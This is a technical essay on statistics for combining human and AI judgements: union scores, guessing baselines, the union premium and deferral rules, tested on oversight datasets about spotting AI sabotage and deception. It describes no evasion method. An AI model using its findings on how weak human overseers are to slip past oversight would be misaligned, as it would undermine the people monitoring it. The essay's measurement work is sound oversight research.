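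The correlations are very high partly because these studies define an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Both forecasters face the same outcome, which by itself makes their errors move together. Suppose two people who know nothing about a set of events forecast them independently. Each event has a 50% chance of happening, and their forecasts scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96. These correlations therefore shouldn't be compared with the 0.41 and 0.60 for right and wrong answers.

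### Adding more sources

Adding another person or model can never lower a union score. The new score is the old one plus the share of items that only the new source gets right, and that share can't be negative. Even a source that is usually wrong will raise the score if it is right on even one item that all the others get wrong.

Real methods of combining answers have no such guarantee. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, and the best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, because models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the 98.4% must be luck, since each question got 15 attempts.

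The union score is 100% minus the shared failure rate, which is the percentage of items that every source gets wrong. The headroom is the best source's error rate minus the shared failure rate. With two sources, the four-cell table includes the shared failures. With three or more, people often report a correlation for each pair instead, which isn't enough to calculate the shared failure rate.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example that fits into four questions. Sources A, B and C answer two different tests:

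| Question | Wrong on test 1 | Wrong on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | nobody | A, B and C |
| **2** | A and B | A |
| **3** | A and C | B |
| **4** | B and C | C |

On both tests, each source gets two of the four questions wrong, and each pair of sources shares one wrong question. The two tests therefore have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations. But the union score is 100% on test 1, because at least one source is right on each question, and 75% on test 2, because every source gets question 1 wrong.

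Likewise, the pairwise results for the humans, Sonnet and Gemini give only a range for the union score of all three. The humans and Sonnet both failed on 20.9% of the test items, so all three failed together on at most 20.9%. Sonnet failed on 33.0% of the items. The humans shared 20.9 points of those errors and Gemini shared 25.1. These shares add up to 46.0 points, which is 13.0 more than Sonnet's total, so all three must have failed together on at least 13.0% of the items. The three-way union score is therefore between 79.1% and 87.0%, and narrowing that range requires the item-by-item answers.

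Josef Chen also measured how misleading pairwise figures can be, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. The union score was therefore 94.8%, which left 11.2 points of headroom above the best model's 83.6%. Chen used a standard statistical model to predict the shared failure rate from the pairwise correlations, and got 2.1% to 2.3%. The prediction is accurate for two models and gets worse as the pool grows.

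Suppose every source fails on the same 5% of questions, and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two sources both fail on 5% + (95% × 0.2²) = 8.8% of questions. Five sources all fail on 5.03%, and adding more sources can never bring this below 5%. The pairwise correlation doesn't separate the questions every source fails from failures that coincide by chance, so a model fitted to it predicts that the rate of shared failure will fall toward zero as the pool grows.

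Some of the 17 problems may not be real failures. A wrong answer key or an overly strict grader would fail all 67 models, and if 3% of the problems had such a fault, that would account for about ten of the 17. Such faults are less likely in Chen's programming test because it includes only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed on five of those 63 problems (7.9%).

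The question format also matters. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the correct answer. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. On the 79 questions with complete results, a panel of five AI judges marked all 18 models wrong on ten (12.7%). The smaller pool of models explains some of the change, but accuracy also fell from 66% to 51% for the 11 models that took both versions. When dozens of models choose from listed options, at least one is likely to pick the right letter without working out the answer.

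### Sampling error

The cells that matter most are often small, so their estimates are uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' study, the opportunity was 85 items out of 952, or 8.9%. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 0.92 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 7.1% to 10.7%, or 68 to 102 items. Estimating an opportunity of this size to within one percentage point would take about 3,100 items.

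Estimates from single datasets are much less precise. In SHADE-Arena, 14 of 64 transcripts (21.9%) were judged correctly only by the humans, and the 95% Wilson interval, which is designed for small counts, runs from 13.5% to 33.4%. Shared failures are also rare. The interval for Chen's 17 out of 330 is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the interval for the five programming problems is 2.6% to 17.6%.

These intervals treat each item as a separate draw, so they are often too narrow. The 800 Attune items in the larger study came from 172 groups of related conversations, so they carry less information than 800 unrelated items would. Raters are a sample too, and each one answers many items. Shi and colleagues resampled only the items when they estimated the accuracy of the unassisted majority vote on Liar's Bench, and got an interval of 42% to 52%. For individual raters, they resampled both the items and the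 people. That interval was wider, at 39% to 53%, even though it used three times as many answers.

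## Correcting the score for guessing and chance

Suppose a coin does the human's job. Heads means yes and tails means no, so on yes/no items the coin is right half the time, including on half of the items the AI gets wrong. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the expected union score of the AI and the coin is

*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2

An AI that is right 64% of the time therefore gets a union score of about 82% with a partner that guesses without looking at the items.

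Real overseers can be hard to distinguish from the coin. In the larger oversight study, by Shi and colleagues, the small open model Qwen correctly judged 63.8% of 105 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a yes/no test of spotting sabotage. The human raters correctly judged 61.0%, and the union score was 83.8%. With a coin in place of the humans, the expected union score is 81.9%. The humans were right on 21 of Qwen's 38 errors. A coin would be right on 19 on average, and on 21 or more about 31% of the time.

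The smaller study, by Xu and colleagues, provided even less evidence that its human raters did better than chance. They were right on 14 of the AI's 27 SHADE-Arena errors, and coin flips would be right on 13.5 on average.

Three other datasets in the larger study also have two possible answers: SafeAgentBench (carry out the task or refuse), Attune (one reply or the other) and Liar's Bench (deceptive or not).

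| Dataset | Items | Qwen alone | Union with humans | Expected union with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHADE-Arena** | 105 | 63.8% | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| **SafeAgentBench** | 511 | 76.9% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| **Attune** | 412 | 41.0% | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| **Liar's Bench** | 371 | 36.9% | 53.9% | 68.5% |

The last column applies the formula above to the accuracies Shi and colleagues published; they did not make this comparison themselves. The coin looks even better when the AI is Sonnet or Gemini. In nine of the 12 pairings of these four datasets with the three models, the coin's expected union score is higher than the humans' actual score.

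### Why a coin scores so well

When two sources disagree on a yes/no item, one of them must be right, so the union score counts every disagreement as solved, whatever caused it. A partner who knew nothing and always said the opposite of the AI would bring the union score to 100%.

The union score also assumes that someone can choose the right answer when the human and the AI disagree, which is no easier than the original overseer's job. If the AI labels a transcript harmless and the human labels it suspicious, the chooser has to work out whether it is suspicious, and anyone who can do that doesn't need either answer.

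Guessing matters much less when people have to write their own answers, because a random guess is unlikely to be right. One FACTS Search question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. One of the three unassisted raters found the right name, Nicolas Winding Refn, after nearly ten minutes, and the other two named the wrong directors. On this dataset, the raters were right on about 80% of Qwen's errors, and almost none of that was due to luck.

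Questions with several options are in between. With four options, a random guess is right on a quarter of the questions the AI gets wrong. Each CulturalBench question requires four true/false judgements, so someone guessing each at random has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. But 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true option, and someone who noticed this and marked one option true at random would get about 23% of the questions right. A union score that pools several formats mixes these chance levels, so researchers should calculate the guessing baseline separately for each dataset.

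### Separating knowledge from guessing

Teachers have long corrected multiple-choice tests for guessing. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest with a chance *g* of being right, they score *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

The humans were right on 55.3% of Qwen's errors on SHADE-Arena, so *k* would be (0.553 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 11%, which is four of the 38 errors. But on Liar's Bench, they were right on only 26.9% of Qwen's errors, which gives *k* = −46%, and a share can't be negative. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer pick at random, but deceptive messages may mislead them the same way they misled the model.

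A better check is to compare how often the humans disagree with the AI when it is wrong and when it is right. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would disagree half the time in both cases, and someone who always contradicted the AI would disagree every time. Disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong only if it is more common when the AI is wrong. The following rates are also calculated from the published accuracies and union scores.

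| Dataset | Humans disagree when Qwen is wrong | Humans disagree when Qwen is right |
|---|---|---|
| **SHADE-Arena** | 55% (21 of 38) | 36% (24 of 67) |
| **SafeAgentBench** | 60% (71 of 118) | 8% (31 of 393) |
| **Attune** | 36% (87 of 243) | 39% (66 of 169) |
| **Liar's Bench** | 27% (63 of 234) | 19% (26 of 137) |

The human raters were clearly doing more than guessing on SafeAgentBench. Judged against the reference answers, there is no sign that they were on Attune, although on 87 items only the human raters were correct. The differences on SHADE-Arena and Liar's Bench are about two standard errors, which is only suggestive.

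In the smaller study's SHADE-Arena results, the humans disagreed with the AI on 52% of its errors and 65% of its correct answers. With 64 transcripts, the difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that the 14 transcripts were missed opportunities to catch sabotage.

This check can also show that raters are useful when a coin gets a higher union score. When Sonnet is the AI on SafeAgentBench, the union score is 88.3% with the humans and 89.1% with a coin. But a developer would much rather have the humans, because they disagreed with Sonnet on 46% of its errors and under 5% of its correct answers.

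### Treating each answer as a random draw

The coin is an extreme case, but every source has some probability of being right on each item, because a model's answer can change between tries and a different rater might have picked up the task. Each recorded answer is one draw, and the union score gives credit if any source's draw happened to be right.

Random variation can keep a union score up even when accuracy falls. On SHADE-Arena, the three-person vote was right about 61% of the time and single raters 56%, but the union score with Sonnet was 84.9% for both. On Liar's Bench, single raters were slightly less accurate than the vote (45.8% against 46.9%) but had a slightly higher union score with Sonnet (63.2% against 61.5%). Some raters were unsure. In one Liar's Bench case, all three unassisted raters correctly called a message deceptive, although one reported no confidence at all.

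The *single-commit ceiling* removes the credit for having several chances to be right. It is the best accuracy possible for a rule that knows each source's probability of being right on every item but must choose one source before seeing which answer is right. The rule picks the source with the highest probability on each item, so the ceiling is the average of those highest probabilities.

The *union premium* is the union score minus this ceiling. Suppose that on some item the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the human has a 50% chance. The ceiling is 60%. If the chance elements in their answers are independent, at least one is right with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%, so the premium is 20 points. In general, for independent draws,

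premium = P(the best source is wrong) × P(at least one other source is right)

The premium can be very large when there are many weak sources. Chen gives the example of ten sources that each have a 10% chance of being right on every question. No rule that picks one of them can score above 10%, but the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%. The union score therefore includes 55.1 points that no such rule can achieve.

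These calculations assume independent draws. If the ten sources always succeeded and failed together, the union score would also be 10% and there would be no premium. Independence is reasonable for a human and an AI who answer separately, as long as the probabilities are specific to each item. Their errors then overlap because some items are hard for both, which the probabilities already include.

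The single-commit ceiling still gives credit for the coin's lucky guesses, though. If Qwen always gave the same verdict on a given SHADE-Arena transcript, its probability of being right would be zero on the 38 it gets wrong, while the coin's would be 50%. A rule based on these probabilities would use the coin on all 38, so the ceiling would be 81.9%, equal to the coin's union score, and the premium would be zero. The rule would be using the information that Qwen is certain to be wrong, which on a yes/no item is enough to determine the answer. The ceiling therefore needs the guessing check as well.

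### How large the premium is for language models

Nobody has published these quantities for human overseers, but Teng-Ruei Chen calculated them for 11 small open language models. Each model had answered each question 30 times, so the share of correct answers estimates its probability of getting that question right. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

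| Benchmark | Best single model | Single-commit ceiling | Union score | Union premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.37 |
| **MATH-500** | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.54 |
| **GPQA Diamond** | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.10 |

On MATH-500, the union score is 8.6 points above the best model's score. No rule that commits to one model could capture 3.5 of those points, which is about two-fifths of the gap. On the other two benchmarks, the share that no such rule could capture is 12% to 14%.

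The premium comes from a minority of questions. It is above zero on only 13 of the 500 GSM8K questions, because at least one model was right all 30 times on nearly all the others. On GPQA Diamond, it is above zero on 73 of 198. Where it is above zero, it averages 14 to 16 points on all three benchmarks.

The size of the premium also depends on which models and grading program are used. The GPQA Diamond premium was 0.55 points for a pool of three Qwen models and 7.73 for the pool without them. Three grading programs, applied to the same answers from all 11 models, gave premiums between 5.10 and 6.63 points. Adding a source can never lower the union score, but it can lower the premium. Two sources that are each right half the time have a premium of 25 points, which drops to zero if a source that is always right joins them.

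Luck probably accounts for a lot of the remaining gap on GPQA Diamond, from 50.4% to 82.7%, so the gap probably overstates how much a good deferral rule could gain. The models answered at a low temperature, which makes their answers less random, so a model with no idea may pick the same letter nearly every time. If that letter happens to be right, the calculation treats the model as almost certain to succeed. If 11 models each settled on a random letter for each four-option question, at least one would be right on 95.8% of questions, and that would be the single-commit ceiling.

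Chen also tried a simple deferral rule on MATH-500. For each question, the rule picked the model that had done best on similar questions. It scored 79.7% on 100 held-out questions, while always using the model that did best in training scored 80.0%. The ceiling was 85.0% and the union score was 88.3%. Of the 8.6 points between the rule and the union score, 3.3 were premium. Gaining the other 5.3 would require knowing each model's chance of answering each question correctly, and the experiment doesn't show that a rule could learn those chances.

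Stronger models leave less room for a premium. Teng-Ruei Chen's November 2026 follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 30 answers to each MATH-500 question from a Llama model with 76.2% accuracy and two NVIDIA reasoning models, Nano and Super, with 96.1% each. The premium was 0.59 points for all three models together and between 0.22 and 0.52 for the pairs. The earlier pool, which had a premium of 3.54 points, used different models, a larger number of them, and different settings, so the drop can't be attributed to model strength alone.

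The follow-up also compared asking different models with asking the same one again. Nano was right 96.1% of the time on one try, and at least one of two tries was right 97.5% of the time. For Nano paired with Super, the second figure was 97.7%. Asking Nano twice therefore gave about nine-tenths of the gain from adding Super. With three answers, Nano alone and the three different models tied at 97.99%.

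Researchers could run the same comparison in an oversight study. If an AI's union score with a second run of itself is close to its union score with a human, most of the human's apparent contribution could come from adding a second attempt. On yes/no items, a coin flip is a harder baseline to beat than a second AI run, because the AI will often repeat its own mistakes.

### The optimiser's curse

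If we pick the source with the highest score from a set of noisy estimates, its estimate will be too high on average, even with no union involved. This is because a source is more likely to rank first when error has raised its estimate. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

Take two sources that are each right with probability 50% on every item. The true single-commit ceiling is 50%, since it makes no difference which one the rule picks. But a researcher who estimates each source's probability from a few answers, and then takes the higher estimate on each item, will get more than that:

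| Answers per source | Average estimate of the ceiling | Average estimate of the premium |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 75.0% | 0 |
| **3** | 65.6% | 9.4 |
| **10** | 58.8% | 16.2 |
| **30** | 55.1% | 19.9 |
| **Unlimited** | 50.0% | 25.0 |

The union score is 75% in every row. With one answer per source, every estimated probability is 0 or 1, so the estimated ceiling equals the union score. A researcher with only that data can't separate the premium from the ceiling.

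The optimiser's curse and the union premium are easy to confuse because both make headroom look more achievable than it is. The curse is an estimation error that shrinks as researchers collect more answers, while the premium is a real difference between two kinds of choosing and would remain even with unlimited data. The curse hides part of the premium because it inflates the ceiling but not the union score. On MATH-500, Chen's average estimate of the premium rose from zero with one answer per model to 2.4 points with five and 3.5 with thirty.

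A single answer per source also makes the union score noisy. In the follow-up study, if a benchmark had kept only one of the 30 answers from each model, its three-model union score would have been anywhere between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answer it kept, a range twice the size of the premium.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured the optimiser's curse for 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, with ten answers from each model to each question. They report that it inflates accuracy by up to 8.7%. This is probably a relative figure, because the largest correction they list is 4.5 percentage points (from 53.6% to 49.1%, on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench). The average correction is much smaller, from 89.4% to 88.8%.

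They developed two ways to correct the estimate. One is to calculate the ceiling with different numbers of answers, fit a curve to the results, and estimate where it would level out with unlimited answers. In their simulations, the bias followed a simple curve only when there were at least about 50 answers per model. They had ten, so they used a more flexible curve and acknowledge that the extrapolation is uncertain.

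The other correction is a statistical model in which every question has a difficulty and a topic, and every language model has an aptitude for each topic. This correction estimates each probability from the answers to all the questions, so a lucky streak on one question has less influence. The result depends on whether the assumed structure is right, so Fowler and colleagues compared the two methods with each other and with simulated data.

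After correction, the average ceiling was 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark. Fowler and colleagues didn't test a deferral rule, so their evidence doesn't show that gains like this are "achievable today with existing models and straightforward inference-time strategies", as they claim. Correcting the ceiling for noise only gives a better estimate of what a rule with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would score. Chen's rule, which used real information about the questions, did no better than a fixed choice of model.

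The paper's headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, is even less achievable in practice. It comes from the union of about 210 answers per question, ten from each model, and assumes a free judge that never makes a mistake. On GPQA Diamond, the union score was 100% with one answer per model, but 21 random guesses among four options would score 99.8%.

### Splitting the sample

A simpler correction is to make the choice using half of the answers and compute the score from the other half. Luck in the first half can still lead to a wrong choice, but it can't raise the score, because the second half wasn't used to make the choice.

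Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, used this method to check an oracle for majority voting. Self-consistency means asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer. Like a vote among raters, it lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. Bahuguna therefore asked how accurate two small models would be on GPQA Diamond if the oracle picked the best number of votes, from one to 32, for each question.

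When Bahuguna used the same 64 answers to choose the number of votes and to score that choice, the result was 46.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 40.7% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna then split the answers at random into two halves of 32, chose the number of votes with one half and scored it with the other, and averaged over 500 splits. The results fell to 43.9% and 38.1%. A single answer was right 34.2% and 27.3% of the time, so the split removed nearly a fifth of each model's apparent gain over a single answer.

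The split estimate tends to be a little too low, because a choice based on half the answers will sometimes be wrong, while the ordinary estimate tends to be too high. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true ceiling, ignoring sampling error.

### A second group of raters

The same idea works for human oversight. The items on which only the humans were right include some that people can reliably judge and some where the raters got lucky. A second group of raters can separate the two:

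1. Collect answers from the AI and from a *selection group* of raters, and list the items on which only the humans were right.
2. Mix the listed items with items from the other three cells, and give them to a *test group* of new raters who haven't seen the AI's answers.
3. Run the AI again on the same items.
4. Subtract the AI's new accuracy on the listed items from the test group's accuracy on them, and multiply by the listed items' share of the full set.

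The result estimates how much a deferral rule would gain over the AI alone if it had the list but could use only fresh answers.

Suppose an AI makes 200 errors on 1,000 yes/no items and repeats them every time. People reliably recognise 40 of these errors and guess on the other 160. The selection group will be right on about 120 of the errors, 40 by recognition and 80 by guessing, so the measured opportunity is 12% of all items. On those 120, the test group will be right on the same 40 and on about half of the 80 that the selection group guessed correctly. That makes about 80 correct answers, so the corrected gain is 8% of all items.

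Half of that 8% still comes from guessing, because random guesses are sometimes right on items the AI gets wrong. On yes/no items, researchers can remove this part by doubling the number of items both groups got right and subtracting the number the selection group got right. Here that gives (2 × 80) − 120 = 40, or 4% of all items, which is the share people actually recognised. The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random, so it can fail in the same way as the teachers' correction did on Liar's Bench.

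The two groups can agree without understanding the items. If most people tend to call messages honest, both groups will be right on every honest message that the AI wrongly flags, and wrong on many of the deceptive ones. The test group therefore has to answer items from the other cells too, so researchers can check whether it disagrees with the AI less often when the AI is right. A second group can also fail to expose a wrong reference answer if that answer matches a common mistake.

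The list needs to be fairly long. With 21 items and one new answer to each, the standard error of the test group's accuracy is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to tell 50% from 65%. The larger study had roughly 500 items that only the humans got right, and using those would reduce the standard error to about two points.

Researchers could do a version of this with that study's existing answers. Each item has three unassisted answers from different people, so each rater can take a turn as the selection group while the other two serve as the test group. This would measure the value of a single rater's judgement. Measuring the value of a vote of three would require at least six raters per item.

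## Estimating how much a deferral rule could capture

A deferral rule has to choose between the human and the AI using information available at the time, such as the question, the type of task, or how confident each source is. Call this information the signal. The *signal-restricted ceiling* is the best accuracy possible for any rule that uses only a stated signal. To calculate it, group the items by the value of the signal, find which source is right more often in each group, and use that source for the whole group:

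signal-restricted ceiling = average over items of max[P(human right | signal), P(AI right | signal)]

A simple deferral rule could choose between human and AI judgements by dataset name. In the larger oversight study, by Shi and colleagues, the humans beat Sonnet on only two of the eight datasets, by 33 items on SafeAgentBench and by one item on Liar's Bench. The best such rule would use the humans on those two and Sonnet on the other six. It would gain 34 of the 3,163 test items over Sonnet alone, or 1.1 points, which is 9% of the headroom. In the smaller study, by Xu and colleagues, the humans were ahead only on Hidden Agenda, so the same kind of rule would gain one item, or 0.1 of the 8.9 points of headroom. These figures are a little high, because a lead of one item could easily be luck.

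Shihab and colleagues prove that the quantities always come in this order:

best single source ≤ best tested rule ≤ signal-restricted ceiling ≤ union score

The order assumes that the tested rules include "always use the human" and "always use the AI". Many individual rules do worse than the best single source. The single-commit ceiling is the special case in which the signal is each source's true chance of being right on each item. A rule that also uses the answers themselves could in principle exceed this ceiling and recover some of the union premium, because bad answers can sometimes be recognised from their content.

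### A high union score with nothing to gain

Suppose an AI marks each of its answers "sure" or "unsure". The human works separately, and within each group the human's errors are independent of the AI's.

| | Items | AI right | Human right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI sure** | 600 | 480 (80%) | 390 (65%) | 558 |
| **AI unsure** | 400 | 220 (55%) | 200 (50%) | 310 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 590 (59%) | 868 (86.8%) |

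The union score is 86.8% and the headroom is 16.8 points. But the AI is the better source in both groups, so the best possible rule based on this signal always uses the AI. The signal-restricted ceiling is therefore 70%, and the gain is zero.

The AI's marks contain information, since its accuracy drops from 80% to 55% when it is unsure. But they are useless for deferral because the human's accuracy also drops and never exceeds the AI's. Shihab and colleagues prove more generally that a signal offers no gain exactly when one source is at least as good as the others for every value of the signal. If the human were right on 60% of the "unsure" items instead of 50%, deferring those 400 items would gain 20 correct answers, or two percentage points.

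### How deferral rules work

The commonest rule is a confidence threshold. Researchers build one as follows:

1. Collect human answers, AI answers, reference answers and the AI's confidence on a fitting set.
2. Convert the raw confidence scores into estimated probabilities of being right.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the accuracy that would result from using the human's answer whenever the AI's confidence is below it.
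4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.
5. Apply it, unchanged, to a separate test set.

Xu and colleagues tried this rule and three variants. One added a second threshold for the human's confidence, one used whichever source was more confident, and one deferred only if the AI's confidence was below its threshold and lower than the human's. They fitted the thresholds on 634 items, separately for each dataset except the three small deception datasets, which they pooled. For the two-threshold rule, they searched 10,201 pairs of values, and for deception they had only about 122 items to judge them by. With so many pairs and so few items, some pairs will look good by chance.

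*Learning to defer* replaces the threshold with a model trained to predict whether to use the human's or the AI's judgement. The training data record whether each was right on each item. Shi and colleagues trained such a model on 794 questions. It predicts how much better a human would do than Qwen, using Qwen's internal state just after Qwen has processed the question and before it answers. This prediction is more useful for a deferral rule than the AI's confidence alone, which doesn't directly measure how well the human would do.

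Whatever the method, the accounting is the same. Starting from the AI's answers,

accuracy = AI accuracy + share of items deferred where only the human is right − share deferred where only the AI is right

A rule therefore gains only if it defers more opportunity items than risk items. The smaller study had 85 opportunity items and 266 risk items, so a rule that deferred at random would have done about three times as much harm as good. To gain anything, a rule had to be more than 3.1 times as likely to defer an opportunity item as a risk item. In the larger study, with Sonnet, that threshold was 1.2 times.

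Counting only the errors a rule corrects can make a harmful rule look good. Shihab and colleagues tested a rule that uses the answer of the most confident of eight language models on GSM8K. It corrected 16 of the best single model's errors, 40% of those that at least one other model could have corrected. But it also replaced 39 of that model's correct answers with wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 66.0% to 54.5%.

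### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match the actual success rate, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough for deferral, because an AI that is right on 70% of items and reports 70% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to defer one item rather than another.

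Deferral depends on *discrimination*, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

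Standard calibration methods mostly rescale the scores without reordering them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that this does little for a model that can decline to answer when unsure. The same applies to a one-threshold deferral rule, because if the order of the items stays the same, so do the possible sets of items to defer, and only the threshold's value changes.

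Calibration can matter more for rules that compare two sources, because rescaling each source's confidence separately can change which one is more confident. Shihab and colleagues found that calibration improved their rule of choosing the most confident model by 1.7 to 4.0 points across their four main tests. Even with calibration, the rule was 7.5 points worse than the best single model on GSM8K and at most 1.6 points better on the other tests.

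The confidence signals in the oversight studies were at best moderately good at separating correct judgements from incorrect ones. In the larger study, AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the human raters. In the smaller study, every method of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 0.50, no better than chance, on the deception datasets, which were the tasks most like catching a misbehaving AI.

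### A fact-checking experiment in which deferral worked

The clearest success comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its final answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed with that answer. Human raters, recruited online, did their own research without seeing the AI's work. Sentences got 5.5 human ratings on average, and the majority rating became the human answer.

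The deferral rule used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which happened on 280 sentences.

| Sentences | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **All** (1,918) | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| **AI confidence 0.62 or lower** (280) | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| **AI confidence above 0.62** (1,638) | 92.4% | 82.2% |

The last row follows from the other two. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the humans were right about 200 times and the AI about 169 times. Deferring those sentences to the humans therefore gained about 30 correct answers, or 1.6 points out of 1,918 sentences, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues don't report a union score, but the headroom can't exceed the AI's error rate of 12.3%, so the capture rate was at least 13%.

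The AI's accuracy fell by 32 points on the low-confidence sentences, while the humans' fell by only 11, so the humans became more accurate than the AI on those sentences. This did not happen in the example with the "sure" and "unsure" marks.

The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. They picked 0.62 from the small range where combined accuracy peaked, and they don't describe a separate set for fitting it. Their significance test (p = 0.012) doesn't account for that search. Still, a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and tuning one number on 1,918 sentences risks much less overfitting than tuning several on a few hundred. The gain is probably real but smaller than 1.6 points. Choosing the threshold on half the sentences and testing it on the other half would show how much smaller.

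### Broader oversight tasks

Xu and colleagues used separate fitting and test sets, but their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as their 0.4-point gain. It therefore can't rule out either no gain or a slightly larger one.

The fitted rules left between 93% and 99% of items to the AI, which was sensible given the data. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident relative to the rest of each dataset, it was right 37.7% of the time, and individual unassisted raters were right 28.4% of the time. People without specialist training had little chance of answering many of the questions the AI was unsure about, such as those on graduate-level science. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people could search for evidence about the sentences on which the AI's 50 ratings were split.

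The larger study's rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source over 260 combinations, but this result is hard to interpret. Picking the policies with hindsight favoured the rules. However, the researchers also used the test results to identify the better single source, which could be the humans on one dataset and the AI on another, while the rules had to use thresholds fitted across all the datasets together. Half of the combinations also used human answers given with AI assistance, so the average doesn't cleanly measure what independent human judgements could add.

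Shi and colleagues' trained router for Qwen gives a cleaner comparison because it used only unassisted answers. The published percentages imply that always using the humans' answers would have been right on about 2,034 of 3,147 items, compared with 2,047 for the router and 2,364 for the union. The router therefore captured about 13 of the 330 items that separate the humans from the union, or 4%, about the same as the best rules in the smaller study. On four of the eight datasets its accuracy matched the humans' to the decimal, which suggests that it had mostly learned to send whole datasets to the humans. Its best result was on the reasoning puzzles of BBEH-Safety, where it scored 44.1%, against 40.3% for Qwen and 39.9% for the humans, but its 95% interval of 37.8% to 50.4% includes both of those scores.

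The team also tried routing questions by content. They wrote plain-language rules based on the patterns that Xu and colleagues had noticed, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them to the text of each question. For example, the rules sent facts that anyone could look up and suspected social manipulation to the humans, and most long agent transcripts to the AI. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the AI answers.

On average over the eight datasets, content routing scored about one point below the AI alone. On Liar's Bench it beat the AI by 4.6 points but was 7.0 points worse than the humans alone. On FACTS Search, where the rules favoured humans because the answers are easy to look up, it was 4.2 points worse than the AI, although that difference could be chance. The division between things people detect and things models detect didn't hold on new datasets with a new model.

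### Routing between language models

Researchers have studied deferral far more thoroughly for pairs and pools of language models, where answers are cheap to collect. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks. The best rule in the table is a neural network trained to predict, from the question alone, which models will answer correctly.

| Test | Best single model | Best rule | Union score | Share of gap recovered | 95% interval for best tested gain |
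|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Challenge** (school science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% | 0 to 12.2 points |
| **HellaSwag** (continuing a passage) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% | 0 to 18.8 points |
| **GSM8K** (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% | 0 to 20.9 points |
| **MMLU** (many subjects) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% | 0 to 17.5 points |

The recovered shares are less precise than they look, because the gains behind them are only four, eight, three and seven questions. The last column gives *selection-valid* intervals. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the best model and the best rule were named in advance, but here they were picked from the results. To allow for this, Shihab and colleagues divide the permitted 5% error rate among the union score, every model and every rule, so the interval holds whichever model and rule score best. All four intervals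 start at zero, so the abstract's statement that strong routers beat the best fixed model is stronger than the evidence for the tested set, which consisted of eight "always use this model" policies and only three actual routers.

The same method confirms that the gap between the best model and the union score is above zero on every test, with lower limits from 1.6 points on ARC-Challenge to 18.1 on MMLU. But some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, since three of the four tests offer only four options per question.

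*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a much larger comparison, which tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with several ways of representing the questions. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the union score. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by an average of only 0.22 points. One of the simplest methods, which finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was always near the top.

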